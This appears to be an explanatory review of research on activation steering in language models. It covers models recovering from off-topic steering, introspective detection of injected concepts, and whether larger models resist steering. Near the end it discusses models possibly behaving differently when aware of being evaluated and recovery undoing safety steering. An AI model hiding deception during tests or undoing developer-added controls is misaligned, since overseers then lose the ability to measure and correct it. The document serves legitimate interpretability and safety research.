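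This is reasonable evidence that the 26 features contribute to restarts, but they do not reliably indicate off-topic text. About half of them were no more active, or were less active, when the text was off topic. A further test on 20 new questions provides weaker evidence than the paper's reported reductions of 30% to 45% suggest. With all 26 features removed, the rate fell from 5.0% to 3.8%, a 24% reduction that amounts to roughly three answers out of about 240 in each condition.

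One experiment tested whether the model detects the steering itself by having the unsteered model continue the openings of steered, off-topic answers. The unsteered model started over in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of its restarts improved the answer. With steering on the same questions, the model started over in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts succeeded. The model can therefore notice the problem from the text alone, without detecting the added vector. Continued steering seems to interfere with both noticing the problem and correcting it.

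A second control tests what keeps the model on topic after a restart. Any relevant text might be enough, since the model tends to continue whatever it has just written. The control compares the text after the restart in 447 successful recoveries with steered text in two other situations, using a judge's relevance grades.

| Text graded | Average score |
|---|---|
| Steered text with no prepared opening | 8.7 |
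| Steered continuation of a relevant opening of matching length | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after its restart | 54.5 |

The relevant opening accounts for about half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the model's own correction may be more helpful context than a generic opening, or that self-correction may activate other mechanisms in later layers. Selection may also explain part of the rest. All 447 answers were selected because their last attempt scored higher than their first, but the continuations of prepared openings were not filtered this way. A fairer comparison would include the restarts that failed.

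### Detecting an injected concept

A model might also detect steering before it affects the text. McKenzie and colleagues cite Jack Lindsey's 2025 paper *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models* as evidence that models can sometimes detect when someone has altered their activations, and that such introspective abilities increase with scale. According to the forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, training a model to recognize steering is also fairly easy.

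However, detecting steering and resisting it are separate abilities. A model could correctly report an injected concept of an owl and still keep writing about owls. The unsteered model that continued off-topic openings corrected itself even though there was no vector to detect. Researchers could test whether detection leads to resistance by training one copy of a model to recognize injected concepts, leaving another copy unchanged, and comparing the relative strength needed to change their answers. If both needed the same strength, better detection in larger models would not make them harder to steer.

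### The argument that steering may soon stop working

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that the usable range of steering strengths may disappear as models improve. Below this range, the model recovers from the steering, and above it, the model loses its abilities. If the lower limit rises with model size until it reaches the upper one, no strength will work.

The post tested this on Google's Gemma 3 models by asking what type of bird a caracara is (it is a falcon). The steering vector was the difference between the activations for "owl" and "hawk" in a sentence about the caracara. At each strength, the post counted how many answers contained "owl" and measured the damage by the model's score on five simple Python problems. The range of strengths that produced "owl" without much damage was narrower in larger models, and the largest ones became incoherent before they gave the wrong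 answer. Two more questions, about geography and planets, showed the same pattern in the three smaller models.

Larger models may seem to resist steering mainly because they know more, rather than because they respond less to the vector. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 88% and a large model gives it 99.9%, with the rest going to the wrong answer. The wrong answer then starts 2 logits behind in the small model and about 7 behind in the large one. If a given relative strength adds the same number of logits in both, the large model needs about 3.5 times the push. If both models also write gibberish above the same relative strength, the large one may reach that point before its answer changes, yet still have a wide range of usable strengths for a change of tone.

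The author largely accepts this, writing in the comments that producing a specific false fact is probably an unusually hard task for steering, and that larger models may store facts more redundantly across layers. The author is worried about the trend across model sizes. But larger models have probably learned the facts better, so the trend could have the same cause. The damage measure is also coarse, since it uses five Python problems and each one changes the score by 20 points.

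Two commenters suggest that better methods might outperform the simple steering in this experiment. One argues that larger models may organize their activations in more complicated ways, so that moving them in a straight line by adding a vector produces unnatural activations. The other recommends steering more layers. This commenter also reports that a different method, based on the structure of the model's weights, showed no clear limit in Gemma 3 up to 12 billion parameters. That result is encouraging for steering in general but doesn't show that adding one vector still works. The author replies that depending on people to keep finding better methods is riskier than having one that works at every size.

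### Steering the most advanced models

None of these size comparisons includes a model with more than 70 billion parameters. Outside researchers could steer larger models whose weights are public, but not commercial models whose weights are secret. According to UC San Diego, the *Science* study's researchers believe their method would work with any open-source model. The forum post's author has the impression that removing SAE features still works in the most advanced Claude models, but gives no measurements.

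An older Claude model may have resisted steering somewhat. One commenter on *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* recalls that Golden Gate Claude often tried to talk about something other than the bridge and sometimes briefly succeeded. This anecdote includes no count of how often it happened and no comparison with a smaller model.

The question matters for safety tests because developers may want to use steering to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested. The forum post quotes the evaluator Apollo, which could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, showed low rates of deception partly because it was aware of the evaluation. The post's author suspects that steering against a vague inference, such as that a conversation is a test, may do less harm than steering against a well-known fact about birds.

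In their recovery experiments, McKenzie and colleagues steered only towards harmless topics, so they don't know whether a model would also recover from steering towards harmful content. Recovery could protect a model against an attacker who alters its activations, but it could also undo steering that a developer adds for safety.
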